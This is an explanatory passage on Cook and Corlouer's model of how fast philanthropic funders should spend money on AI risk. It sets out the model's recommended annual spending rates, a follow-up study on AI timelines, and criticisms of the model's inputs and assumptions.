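The last factor reduces the value of later success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest total. Money left over when AI arrives adds nothing to this total, unless the user allows for a "fire alarm", a short period when the funder knows that AI is about to arrive and can still spend some of the remaining money.

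The assumption about yearly returns strongly favours steady spending. A funder who spends $800 million on research in one year gets only 1.9 times as much research as she would for $100 million. If she instead spends $100 million in each of eight years, she ends up with about seven times as much as one such year produces, even after some of it has gone out of date. She would therefore do badly by saving everything for the end, even if she knew exactly when advanced AI would arrive. In Cotton-Barratt's models, by contrast, returns diminish as total work accumulates, regardless of how much is done in any one year.

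### The recommended rates

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. These are the approximate averages for 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
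| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The hard cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022.

They estimated that donors were actually spending at most 3% a year. Open Philanthropy had about $17.8 billion in total and spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. If at least a sixth of the total was meant for AI risk, it spent less than 3% of its AI money that year. The sixth is a guess, however. If the true share was a twelfth, the rate was over 5%, and the gap disappears for some of the cases in the table.

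A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AI will probably arrive by 2030, because savings would have little time to grow, but a reason to spend more slowly if AI is further off. The funder starts on the flat part of the S-curve, where extra preparedness hardly helps, so with more time she may do better to save until she can afford to reach the steep part.

In the one-dollar example, a higher return favours waiting. But for a whole fund, a higher return also replaces more of the money spent, so the funder can spend a larger share each year without shrinking the fund. When Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell, although it stayed above the rate at which donors were spending.

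The best plan raised the chance of success by 15% compared with spending 4% of the money each year forever, half on research and half on influence, assuming medium difficulty and a median date of 2040 for advanced AI. In the other cases, the gain ranged from about 2% to 39%. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain turns a 20% chance of success into 23%.

In November 2022 Cook added a version that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once. In that version, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6%, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that these results came from few samples. The results still support faster spending, but the case is much weaker than the table suggests.

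*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), a follow-up, examines how much a funder gains by correcting her beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. If she went from being almost certain of a 2039 median to almost certain of a 2027 median, changing her spending plan to match made success 35 to 40% more likely by her new estimate. The opposite change in belief gave a gain of about 20%. Changing the probability she gave to the earlier date by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference. A funder can therefore choose a spending rate without first settling when advanced AI will arrive, as long as she isn't confident in the wrong date.

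Cook and Corlouer built a second model that is closer to Ord's distinction between direct and meta-level work. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up on direct work that soon loses its value. She should use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year if her median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10% if it is 2030. She can therefore spend money quickly and still leave direct work until later, if the money goes into building up the field.

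### Problems with the model

Cook wrote that he had thought about each of about forty inputs for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". To estimate how quickly research loses relevance, for example, he guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if advanced AI arrived in 2050. That implies a loss of between 3% and 12% a year, and he used 3%, the rate in that range most favourable to spending early. At 12%, research would lose half its value in under six years, and a funder who expected a long wait would have much more reason to save. Research that doesn't depend on a particular kind of AI might stay useful for longer.

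The model's 20% annual growth rate for money was also soon out of date. Cook based it on the growth of the movement's total wealth from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. More than half of the 2022 total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out. Without his $17 billion, the total had grown by only 6 or 7% a year. The bankruptcy also showed that people who save money to give later can lose all of it.

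Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it largely ignores research paid for by others. If academics and AI companies do a lot of safety work anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. This is the old objection that others will do the work as the danger approaches, and it is strongest when AI is far away. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AI and that returns stay the same over time. In practice, grantmakers in 2022 had too few large projects to fund and too few people to assess them, so a funder who suddenly tripled her spending might have wasted much of it.

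Trammell thought the model's approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of it has to consider how other donors will respond, which makes the problem a game and much harder to solve. He also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent during a fire alarm depended on whether the user entered the amount in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that his main results assumed no spending after an alarm, so this mistake didn't affect them. He later called the model a crude treatment of the question. He guessed that money would most likely be useless once superintelligent AI existed, so it made sense to donate more aggressively.

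Trammell's point about other donors matters most to people with little money. Suppose all donors together have $4 billion and spend 3% of it a year, when 5% would be best. They are then spending $80 million a year too little. A donor with $1 million who agrees with the 5% figure should give it all now, if she can find a good grant, rather than spend $50,000 a year, because even her whole million would close only a small part of the gap. If she thinks the large funders are spending too fast, she should save all of it for the same reason.
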